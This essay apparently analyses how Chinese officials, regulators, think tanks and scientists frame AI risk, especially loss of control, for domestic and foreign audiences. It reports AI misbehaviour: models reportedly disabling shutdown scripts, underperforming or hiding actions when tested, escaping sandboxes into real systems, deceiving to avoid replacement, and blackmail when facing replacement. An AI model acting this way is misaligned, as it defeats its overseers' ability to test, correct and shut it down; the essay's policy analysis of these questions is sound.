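| Foreign restrictions on technology | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists and organized crime | Yes | Not among the six |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Not among the six |
| Unequal access for poorer countries | Yes, with offers of help | Not among the six, but discussed elsewhere in the essay |

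Only the two rows on closed foreign models and careless Chinese users are clearly domestic. Both topics would be awkward in a UN speech. A diplomat would start a quarrel by attacking American models by name, and would draw attention to a weakness by complaining about Chinese users.

Equal access, which helps China win votes and customers in developing countries, appears in Chen's statements as well as in texts for foreigners. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen called AI an "international public good" and wanted to help the Global South close its "intelligence gap." But access is more prominent in the diplomatic texts and serves a different purpose there. They present it as a problem that China offers to solve, whereas the nearest entry in Chen's list is the monopoly of advanced countries, of which China is itself a victim.

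Foreign restrictions on technology are the strongest common theme. Zhang Jun complained about them in New York in 2023 and Chen did so in *Qiushi* in 2025, and both the Initiative and Chen's second essay also do. Chinese officials list these restrictions among the risks, but Western compilations of Chinese statements about AI risk tend to leave them out because they are not a safety risk as the compilations use the term.

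Chinese readers do hear about loss of control from other writers. On July 19, 2026, two days after Xi's keynote, a Xinhua commentary in Chinese repeated his line that measures against loss of control must keep pace with AI. It added that China was working to stop runaway technology from harming human well-being, and linked this work to the 2023 Initiative. It also said that many developing countries lack computing power, data and talent. The absence of loss of control from Chen's list therefore reflects his choice of subjects, not a rule against discussing the danger at home.

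### Beijing and the calls to slow down

Chen's essay appeared the same weekend as an American argument about whether AI was moving too fast. On September 12, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to slow the pace of improvement in AI models. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that covered the essay, saw no sign that the two were coordinated. A minister's essay usually takes weeks to draft and clear, so Chen was probably not responding to Amodei.

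*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) links China's warning that AI threatened its stability with its dismissal of the American calls. Those calls came from companies and their researchers, so Beijing was not turning down an offer from the US government. Neither government wanted to slow down. The Straits Times ran a related headline about President Trump brushing off AI "doomsaying" to guard the American lead.

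"Fearmongering" is the word most often quoted from the Chinese response. Thorbecke (2026) quotes it in the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* but attributes it only to "Beijing," without giving a speaker, outlet or date. It might come from a foreign ministry briefing or from a newspaper commentary, which would carry much less authority. Until someone traces it, the quotation is weak evidence of what the government thinks and doesn't show which audience heard it.

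One identifiable critic is *Global Times*, which attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The tabloid belongs to *People's Daily* and publishes in Chinese and English, but its commentary is not an authoritative text.

Beijing's reason, according to Thorbecke, was a suspicion that the calls were meant to hold China back. This closely fits Chen's fourth risk. An official who believes that foreign governments use security as an excuse to restrict technology will see a call for restraint from the leading country as another restriction. Xinhua had already told Chinese readers in its July commentary that making AI trustworthy was not meant to shackle its development. Chinese officials who talk about loss of control are asking for better precautions while development continues at the same speed or faster, so Western readers are wrong to treat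 such talk as support for a pause.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a third view, from industry. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel it too. Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but described the danger as something that comes with success.

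Beijing rejected a slowdown but was still willing to talk. Later in September Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control, and their summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts its value, since Beijing declined a call on a similar line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. The two governments would also use the channel only after something had gone wrong.

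### Concealment or a division of labor

Two explanations could account for the contrast between the ministries. Officials may worry mainly about risks to the regime and discuss them among themselves, but conceal this from foreigners by talking about risks to humanity. Or each ministry may write about its own job whoever the audience is, as American diplomats and counterintelligence officers would also list different risks.

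The most useful test is to compare what the same author tells different audiences, and a *China Daily* article comes close to allowing this. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarized Chen's essay in English for foreign readers three days after it appeared. The article covers all six subjects in the same order, quotes Chen on "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security," and describes the hostile forces behind it. An official who wanted to hide the regime's fears from foreigners would not have let a state newspaper print that quotation.

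The summary does omit Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber, closed-source ecosystems, the "lobster" agents and the conflict with Iran. Readers would learn that "some countries" can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, but not that Chen had American models in mind. The editors may have cut these details for length or to avoid provoking Washington shortly before Xi and Trump met. Either way, they softened the accusation against foreigners and kept the admission about China's own political worries, which is the opposite of what the concealment explanation predicts.

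If a division of labor explains the differences, agencies addressing the same Chinese audience should also disagree about what is dangerous. In early 2026, several agencies commented on one product, OpenClaw. As *AI Safety in China #26* recounts, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned in February about insecure versions of the software. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plugins and agents that misunderstand their users. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," which warned that the program could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on RedNote, a popular social network. All these warnings were for people in China, so a difference in audience can't explain why the security ministry warned about misinformation and the emergency team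 about plugins.

The same thing happened with Chen's essay. The CAC published it in its magazine on September 13 and the next day released a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk. Two weeks before the essay, CAC official Wang Lihong had presented the regulator's own list of five AI risks at a Beijing press conference, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chinese officials do not seem to share a single list of AI risks, even when they address the same audience within the same two weeks.

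Division of labor is therefore the better explanation, but it does not fully explain the omission. Chen's list goes well beyond the security ministry's own work, into warfare, bias and the supply of chips. Chen could also have included loss of control, especially since Xi had named it in the keynote eight weeks earlier and the essay opened with a summary of Xi's views. Perhaps Chen left it to the regulator, whose framework was due the next day. Or the people who guard the political system may not rank it among the main dangers of AI, however often diplomats mention it.

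## Safety standards in two languages and priorities in one

Chen Yixin left loss of control off his list of AI risks on September 13, 2026. The next day TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns in its preface that AI might move beyond human control. The framework is for both Chinese and foreign readers, with the Chinese and English in one file. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, writes its long AI safety reports for Chinese companies, which are also the audience for the national chatbot standards. These domestic texts show how high specialists rank loss of control when they decide what companies should test.

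### Three versions of the framework

The three versions came out in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, each during national cybersecurity week. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, guided the drafting. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English copy from a European standards project in China, says the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest release, also links the earlier versions to the Initiative.

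Version 3.0 of the framework seems to be more than a diplomatic tool, though a skeptic could see it as one. Research institutes, Chinese companies and the CAC's own technical center helped draft it, and much of the text is advice to developers that would be of little use to a diplomat.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | China's first explicit scenario of this kind |
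| 2.0, September 2025 | The same could happen after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | A principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI has begun to speed up its own development, and some models have refused to shut down or have deceived testers | Reports of recent incidents, and separate categories for agents and robots |

The descriptions of the first two versions come from The Straits Times, which also mentions a later expert commentary on the CAC's website. According to that commentary, the principle added in version 2.0 was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

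Version 2.0 was also more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. The measures include kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in the English-language *China Daily*, similarly describes a change from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI throughout its life.

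The biggest change came with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee says that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

TC260 then reports that some models have already altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working. It says others deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test, or hid what they had done, and some broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems to improve their test scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the break-ins resemble one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

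TC260 now treats loss of control partly as a fault in existing products. It lists this behavior among the inherent flaws of models, after invented facts, unreliable safeguards and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The committee still mentions the older fear, that AI will escape human control, among the technology's wider effects on society.

The emphasis on agents shows in the length of the appendix on managing their risks, which takes up about nine of the 48 Chinese pages, more than the other two appendices together. TC260 also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same sentence it calls innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务), so the warnings aren't an argument for slowing down.

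*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) in Chinese writing on AI. The word can mean that a machine fails to work as its rules or its users intend, or that humans lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that runs into a wall is out of control in the first sense, but it doesn't threaten humanity.

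TC260 uses 失控 in both senses. It applies the word to a single robot whose failure spreads through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, and it also wants AI to remain under human control "always," as Xi did in his July keynote. Counting uses of 失控 would therefore exaggerate Chinese concern about AI that resists its operators. The box on shutdown scripts is better evidence of that concern because its meaning doesn't depend on the word.

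### The Chinese and English texts

The headings of version 3.0 match closely in the two languages. The principle of preventing loss of control, the appendix on agents and the guidelines for developers appear in the same places in both. If TC260 had added loss of control for foreign readers, it probably wouldn't have given it the same position in the Chinese contents.

The main difference again comes from *anquan*. The English headings always translate it as "safety," never "security," which makes the framework sound closer to Western AI safety than parts of it are. For example, the chapter on "inherent safety risks" includes the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. An English reader who looked only at the contents page would not expect to find that there, as a Chinese reader who saw *anquan* would.

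The English headings also translate 衍生, the term for dangers that spread from AI into society, in two ways: "secondary" in the chapter that classifies these risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. The official English version of Xi's keynote uses "secondary", so an editor may have updated one heading to match it and missed the other.

Summaries can also weaken a warning. In the Chinese preface, AI "has already shown" (已显现出) the self-accelerating trend, but in the summary printed with Thorbecke's column in *The Korea Times*, AI "may show" it.

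Chinese coverage of the release was more practical than the preface. The official notice on Xinhua's website included a promise to keep AI "safe and controllable" but did not use the word 失控. Neither did a state television report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), in which officials and specialists discussed data, supply chains, testing and companies' duties. *China Daily* ran an English commentary headlined *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A Chinese viewer who never opened the framework could have taken it for a compliance guide, although the warning about self-acceleration is on its first page of text.

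### A yardstick without legal force

Nobody can prosecute a company for ignoring the framework. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules and sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws.

The framework could still affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained how in a state television interview, which the local news site 杭州网 reprinted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against the companies they supervise, and expects companies that follow it voluntarily to gain customers' trust. Both incentives are plausible, but regulators would still have to decide what to check.

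Chinese regulators currently have few tools for measuring loss of control. In the television report on version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical center, said China lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. If regulators don't yet have routine tests for these more familiar problems, they are unlikely to have a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities.

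Rules for AI agents have gone somewhat further. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and reverse improper behavior by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Under them, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These requirements are much more technical than Xi's line about human control, but they don't set a level of performance that companies must reach.

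Some Chinese lawyers want the government to have stronger powers over AI. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued in an academic journal for a comprehensive AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence and wanted strict conditions on the suspension power to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

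### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

CAICT published a report on AI safety on November 24, 2025, two months after version 2.0 of the framework. The report addresses the order in which Chinese institutions should deal with the risks, which the framework leaves open. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, the report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

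| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Present in today's systems | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
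| Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Often limited | Not specified | Low | Low |

In the middle rows, CAICT ranks a data leak above losing control of AGI, even though it considers loss of control far worse. To see how this can happen, suppose an analyst scores each variable from 1 to 5. To use invented numbers, a data leak might get 2 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 5 for maturity, while loss of control gets 5, 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 12 for the leak and 7 for loss of control, and multiplying them gives 50 and 5. Any method that treats the three variables about equally will produce the same order, because loss of control scores higher on only one of them.

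The calculation also caps severity. On a five-point scale, the end of human control can count for at most two and a half times as much as a leak that scores 2. Someone who believed losing control would be a million times worse than the leak, and gave it a 1 percent chance while considering the leak nearly certain, would expect 10,000 times as much harm from it. Many researchers who fear extinction reason this way. People who agree about the facts can therefore disagree about priorities because they use different scales.

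Maturity is a more debatable variable. Officials can inspect a technology that exists and write useful rules for it, whereas a test for AGI would involve a lot of guesswork, which is a practical reason to start with data leaks. But a technology that doesn't exist yet is also unlikely to cause harm soon, so CAICT comes close to counting the same fact twice. And if controls have to be ready before the first dangerous system arrives, immaturity is a reason to start early. Zhou makes a related argument when he rejects "develop first, regulate later" for AI.

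CAICT asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable, and its list of "frontier risks" includes models that resist alignment. Its medium-low grade is a decision about what to do first, not a dismissal of the danger. This counts against the skeptics' hypothesis, because a think tank writing for Chinese industry would have had no need to discuss AGI if the subject were meant only for foreigners. It is also the clearest support so far for the ranking hypothesis, because diplomats had put human control near the top of their message abroad since 2023, while this state think tank ranked loss of control below chatbots that leak data.

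CAICT has less authority than a ministry, and its ranking is not binding. But it helps write national standards, tests models and organizes companies' safety commitments, so its priorities probably influence what Chinese engineers work on.

### What Chinese tests look for

In the November report, CAICT also compared Chinese tests with foreign ones. It found that the methods overlap, but that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This admission is useful because CAICT runs some of the most important Chinese tests and had no obvious reason to play down its own work on frontier risks.

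CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance draws a similar contrast. An industry alliance tests Chinese models for content, data protection and ethics, to help companies stay within the rules. In the United States, leading laboratories and the evaluator METR look for thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. CAICT also saw global attention moving from large-scale risks to safety problems that hold industry back. Its evidence included Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

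The January report shows that lack of information doesn't explain the Chinese emphasis. CAICT cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84 percent of the time when facing replacement. It recommends that developers explore tests for deception, and its examples come from Western companies and research groups.

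Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for different purposes. CAICT's January report describes Western researchers who read it to catch a model planning something it conceals in its answer. CAICT itself had used the technique to look for forbidden subjects. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the two organizations called this a "new type of content security risk."

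Chinese testing also covers risks other than political content. In 2025, CAICT examined 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the output could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of more advanced malicious prompts. Western laboratories would recognize these as serious tests of misuse. But CAICT didn't name the models in most of its results, so the public can't always tell which ones performed badly.

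Loss of control appears less consistently in the program. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included items on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning made-up facts. Jeffrey Ding concluded in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the benchmark had shrunk, but later corrected himself because he had missed the tests of coding models. The correction shows that the program still covered cyberattacks, but not that it still tested whether models seek power. None of the tests that Ding picked out from the 2026 program explicitly mentions loss of control.

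### The standards a chatbot has to meet

CAICT's benchmarks are voluntary, whereas chatbots must satisfy the CAC before the public can use them. TC260's 2024 requirements for these services mentioned deceptive and self-copying AI but set no test for either, and a later draft dropped a reference to chemical and biological weapons, as Siddiqui and colleagues found.

The CAC released national standards for generative AI in March 2025, and they took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, they require companies to filter training data, standardize how workers label it, and guard against 31 listed risks. Companies must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every kind of content and every language the service offers, and update it at least once a month. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include harm to national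 unity and social stability, the promotion of terrorism, and threats to national security. Some of the other risks resemble those in international standards.

A question bank tests a model's answers. It can reveal that a chatbot praises separatism or explains how to make a bomb, but it can't show whether an agent would disable its own monitoring halfway through a long task. To test that, testers would have to give the agent tools, a realistic setting and an incentive to disable the monitoring. Companies could therefore update their question banks every month and make the content checks stricter every year without testing for the behavior that TC260 described in version 3.0.

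Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI quotes Zhang's view that these rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. The authorities mostly trust laboratories to manage the most extreme risks, although they require a fixed number of test questions and a monthly schedule for political content.

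### Safety as political obedience

Alex Colville of the China Media Project used these standards in 2025 to challenge the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville answered that political security comes first in the official Chinese meaning of AI safety, and that parts of that meaning are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

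His strongest evidence is a set of sample questions that a key body in the drafting process helped create and that its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The questions treat promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's move to democracy as harm to national unity. Academic research or public art can count as extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can count as a national security risk. A company that trained its model to give passing answers to such questions would be teaching it the Party's positions.

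Colville also found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 had contributed to the standards. These companies already knew what the regulator meant by "safety and security" when they promised it. They may also have meant something more, since the commitments included research on frontier safety.

Colville then asked three models from Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek a question in English about Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programs and praised the Chinese government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing as a democratization process there.

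The test shows that political limits reached users who wrote in English, on a subject that the sample questions cover. It put only a few questions to three models, so it can't show how often this happens. It also can't separate the effect of the standard from that of Chinese training data or a company's own caution. An engagement-oriented report that cites Chinese safety tests should explain that a good score may partly reflect compliance with political limits.

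A government can worry about both political content and loss of control. If it wants to control what its chatbots tell citizens, it has another reason to fear a model that ignores instructions. In one chapter of version 3.0, TC260 warns about malicious prompts that make a model produce illegal content and, in the next item, about models that deceive their testers. Sheehan and Singer also found growing concern about loss of control in the standards system that Colville criticizes. Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks.

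A chatbot that fails the political questions can't legally launch, but the framework covering chatbots that might hide their abilities from testers has no legal force. Companies have limited time and staff, so they will put more of both into the tests that decide whether they can sell their product.

### The regulator's warning in September 2026

CAICT had graded loss of control as unlikely in the near term. Nine months later, on September 1, 2026, the CAC's Wang Lihong told a press conference in Beijing that "extreme" loss-of-control risk was emerging and called for a high degree of vigilance. In a state television report carried by the news website 光明网, Wang presented five challenges:

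1. Technical flaws that developers can't fully remove, such as opaque reasoning and bias.
2. Leaps in ability that make cyberattacks easier, together with extreme loss of control.
3. Agents with broad access to a user's computer, which attackers could turn into spies.
4. Misuse, including illegal content, risky biological research and the loss of jobs.
5. "Technological hegemony," meaning export controls, false test reports and foreign values in training data.

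Wang based the warning on recent incidents at several large technology companies, in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Illegal content, the main subject of the chatbot standards, came two places lower on the list. Wang did not say that the list was in order of importance, but a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau would be unlikely to mention extreme loss of control to Chinese reporters if the agency considered it a subject only for summits.

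The incidents only partly weaken CAICT's reasons for a low grade. CAICT was ranking AGI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, while Wang was describing agents that break rules to finish a task. Such agents already exist and have done damage, so they would score high on CAICT's variables of likelihood and maturity and deserve a medium or high priority. The AGI scenario could keep its low grade. TC260 made a similar distinction two weeks later when it called agents' behavior a "prominent" risk and treated AI's self-acceleration as something to watch.

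Loss of control now ranks higher as a concern in official language, but the requirements for companies have changed less. The May guidelines on agents came before Wang's warning, version 3.0 is voluntary, and whether a chatbot can launch still depends on the question bank. A required test for agents that evade shutdown would be much stronger evidence that priorities have changed than another warning.

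In the fifth challenge, Wang accused certain countries of fabricating test reports to discredit other countries' AI, but did not name a report. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing sandbox in August, the kind of behavior that Wang considers a warning sign. If the CAC regards foreign tests of Chinese models as smears, it will have to find such behavior with its own tests, but its technical center says that regular tests of models' safeguards are still missing.

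## Scientists in the Chinese press and on foreign platforms

Chinese scientists warned about loss of control years before the CAC did. Western readers know these warnings mostly from English sources, such as UN briefings and open letters by American nonprofits. If the scientists were only performing for foreigners, they would likely sound calmer in Chinese or avoid the subject.

### Yi Zeng at the UN and in *People's Daily*

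Yi Zeng, who appears in a third of the notes in MIRI's July memo, has discussed the danger with both audiences. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. (Chinese sources put the surname first, as Zeng Yi.)

In July 2023 Zeng briefed the Security Council at its first meeting on AI. Britain, which held the presidency, had invited him and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so he was not there as a Chinese delegate. In the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng offers his "personal view." Most of his briefing was about disinformation, weapons and sustainable development, and only two sentences dealt with human extinction. Zeng said AI could cause extinction even in the near term, because people had found no defense against AI that exploits human weaknesses. The long-term risk he feared was superintelligence, meaning AI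 that surpasses humans in every respect, because nobody had given it a practical reason to protect humankind.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and listed more ordinary worries, including privacy, false information and jobs, so even in New York the extinction warning was one scientist's opinion. The English-language *Global Times* printed the briefing the next day. Zeng's center, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, also posted that text, as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Its wording is slightly stronger than the UN record's, because in it AI might also "replace" humankind as well as cause its extinction. MIRI quotes this version.

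*People's Daily* published its interview with Zeng on January 9, 2026, under a headline about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In the Chinese text, Zeng says that the core risk is "alignment failure and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控). A superintelligence's abilities could amplify even a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. It would also learn bad behavior from online data, which is full of human examples. Zeng says that training on people's feedback, the usual way to teach models human values, would probably not work on a superintelligence. Zeng also describes experiments in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid their misconduct when they recognized a test.

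Zeng did not use the word "extinction" in *People's Daily*. He came closest in his last sentence, saying it was better to slow down a little than to lead society into a danger 万劫不复, an idiom for ruin beyond recovery. His vocabulary was milder, but the whole interview was about superintelligence, and he gave Chinese readers more reasons to worry than he had given the diplomats. The two and a half years between the texts may partly explain this. In that time, researchers published the experiments on deception, and an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence put the subject in the news.

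### What *China Daily* kept and cut

English excerpts appeared online on February 12, 2026, as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), and a nearly identical print version followed the next day.

| *People's Daily*, in Chinese | *China Daily*, in English |
|---|---|
| Many scientists and well-known political and business figures signed the October statement | "Some scientists" supported it, including AI pioneers |
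| Models have deceived people to avoid replacement and hidden misconduct during tests | Cut |
| The core risk is alignment failure and loss of control | Cut |
| Small deviations could have catastrophic consequences | Kept |
| Superintelligence would be even harder to control than to understand | It would be "less controllable" |
| Some developed countries are pressing the accelerator to the floor | Cut, along with all of the interviewer's questions |
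| Developed countries with advanced technology have a special duty to prevent reckless development | The duty falls on "those countries with advanced AI technologies" |
| Slowing down a little is better than rushing | Kept, and used for the headline, "Better slow than sorry" |

Foreigners therefore read a less alarming interview than Chinese readers did, one that kept the conclusion but left out most of the evidence. The editors may have made the cuts to save space. But anyone trying to impress on foreigners that China fears losing control would probably have kept the sentence that named this as the core risk.

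The English sentence about duty omits the word "developed," a small change that matters politically. China calls itself a developing country, so the Chinese sentence puts the heaviest burden on other countries, while the English one includes China.

*China Daily* also added a note that the views "don't necessarily represent" its own. The newspaper prints the same line above other interviews it takes from the Chinese press, so the note is probably not meant to distance it from Zeng in particular. Two examples are *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), with the engineer Wu Hequan, and *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science. Both men had first spoken to Chinese business newspapers.

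### A commentator's questions

The interviewer, Peng Fei, is a staff commentator at *People's Daily*, but the interview is a signed conversation, not a "commentator article," so the answers represent only Zeng's views.

The questions reveal more about the newspaper than the answers do. Peng gave Zeng the standard argument for optimism, that people have always learned to gain from new technology and avoid its harms, and asked why superintelligence should be different. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think for itself and surpass its makers, and Peng did not argue. Peng then said that a loss of control would cross borders, and asked how to keep blind competition from causing one. A staff commentator would be unlikely to say this in print if the editors considered the subject off limits or foolish. The interview also appeared three weeks before Xi, speaking to the Politburo, mentioned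 technology getting out of control, so Peng was not repeating a phrase that Xi had already made safe to use.

Zeng's advice to slow down never became policy. Eight months later Beijing dismissed American calls to do so.

A second interview appeared in late July 2026, after Xi's keynote, and Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, published it in English. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, told *People's Daily* that loss of control was the most concerning AI risk, ahead of misuse and wider effects on society. Xue said that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human engineers. But when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue talked about self-improvement without answering. Much of the conversation was about China's leadership, the UN and help for poorer countries,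 and one question invited Xue to praise the Party's foresight. Xi had already named loss of control himself, so Xue took less of a risk than Zeng had in raising it.

Two interviews are too few to show how much attention *People's Daily* pays to AI risk, and nobody seems to have published a count of its articles on risk and on development. The translated articles lean toward development, though translators don't choose at random. In August 2025 the paper ran an article on AI-driven development by Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the scientists whom Wasil and Durgin quote on the dangers of AI, and Huo, an official of the state planning agency (Zhang and Huo, 2025). A page on AI ethics in the Overseas Edition of July 24, 2026, opened with teachers' fears that students would stop thinking for themselves.

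A useful count of articles about AI risk would have to record each article's main subject and the particular dangers it names, because a keyword search would not be enough. Miao Wei's long article of March 2026, as Tracking People's Daily translates it, warns of systemic risks and uses the formula "safe, reliable and controllable," so a search for either would count it as an article about risk. But two of its three sections are about China's strengths and industrial policy. The dangers Miao names include forgery, data leaks and "cognitive manipulation," and Miao plays down the threat to jobs.

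### Three scientists and their Chinese audiences

Logogram's essay on Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo argues more broadly that such warnings are not a show for foreigners. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches the three gave in China to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. Even if these speeches were meant to deceive foreigners, the essay argues, their main effect would have been on Chinese public opinion.

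Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He was hopeful, but said people might meet either angels or devils. In 2023 he signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defenses, and said people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

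Zhou, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI systems' safety and ability to improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" after the line the two would form if plotted against each other.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China in the 1970s, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. In a 2022 speech, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while robots were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, a problem much closer to a product fault than to a machine uprising. Among present dangers, he worried most about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud.

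The argument works well against the claim that these scientists invented their concern for diplomatic reasons. Huang's 2015 article is especially hard to explain that way because it came eight years before the first AI safety summit. But not all of the essay's evidence is domestic. Zhang gave the 2022 speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which foreigners attend, and the letter Huang signed was in English.

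Experts who speak to a Chinese audience may also be performing for it. Logogram's writer thinks some may comment on AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Experts also avoid contradicting the Party, and some may repeat a message on request. Money is another possible motive, since Zhang works for the security company RealAI and warnings about danger could help Zhou's laboratory win research funds.

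The essay is less informative about whether the scientists influence policy. One modest test is whether they influence their own institutions. Zhou's laboratory produces much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities, although SafeWork-R1, the model meant to show his approach, uses a fairly standard training method. Huang once said that people should invest as much in responding to risks as in development, but his academy has not been a major source of safety research. If his warnings have not changed the priorities of the academy he chairs, they are unlikely to have changed the state's.

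In September 2026 TC260 described models that resist shutdown and misbehave less openly when tested, much as Zeng had in January. This similarity doesn't settle the question either, because TC260's drafters could have read about the same experiments without Zeng's help.

The three men were chosen for the essay partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so they can't stand for Chinese scientists in general. Chinese academics evidently debate the subject in Chinese too, and some are more doubtful than these three. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in a Chinese journal of international politics that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is a trap, because it hides how differently the two technologies work and reduces world politics to a contest between two powers. In another leading journal, Yang Qingfeng (2025), who studies technology ethics at Fudan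 University, treats superintelligence as a break in human existence rather than the next step in steady progress.

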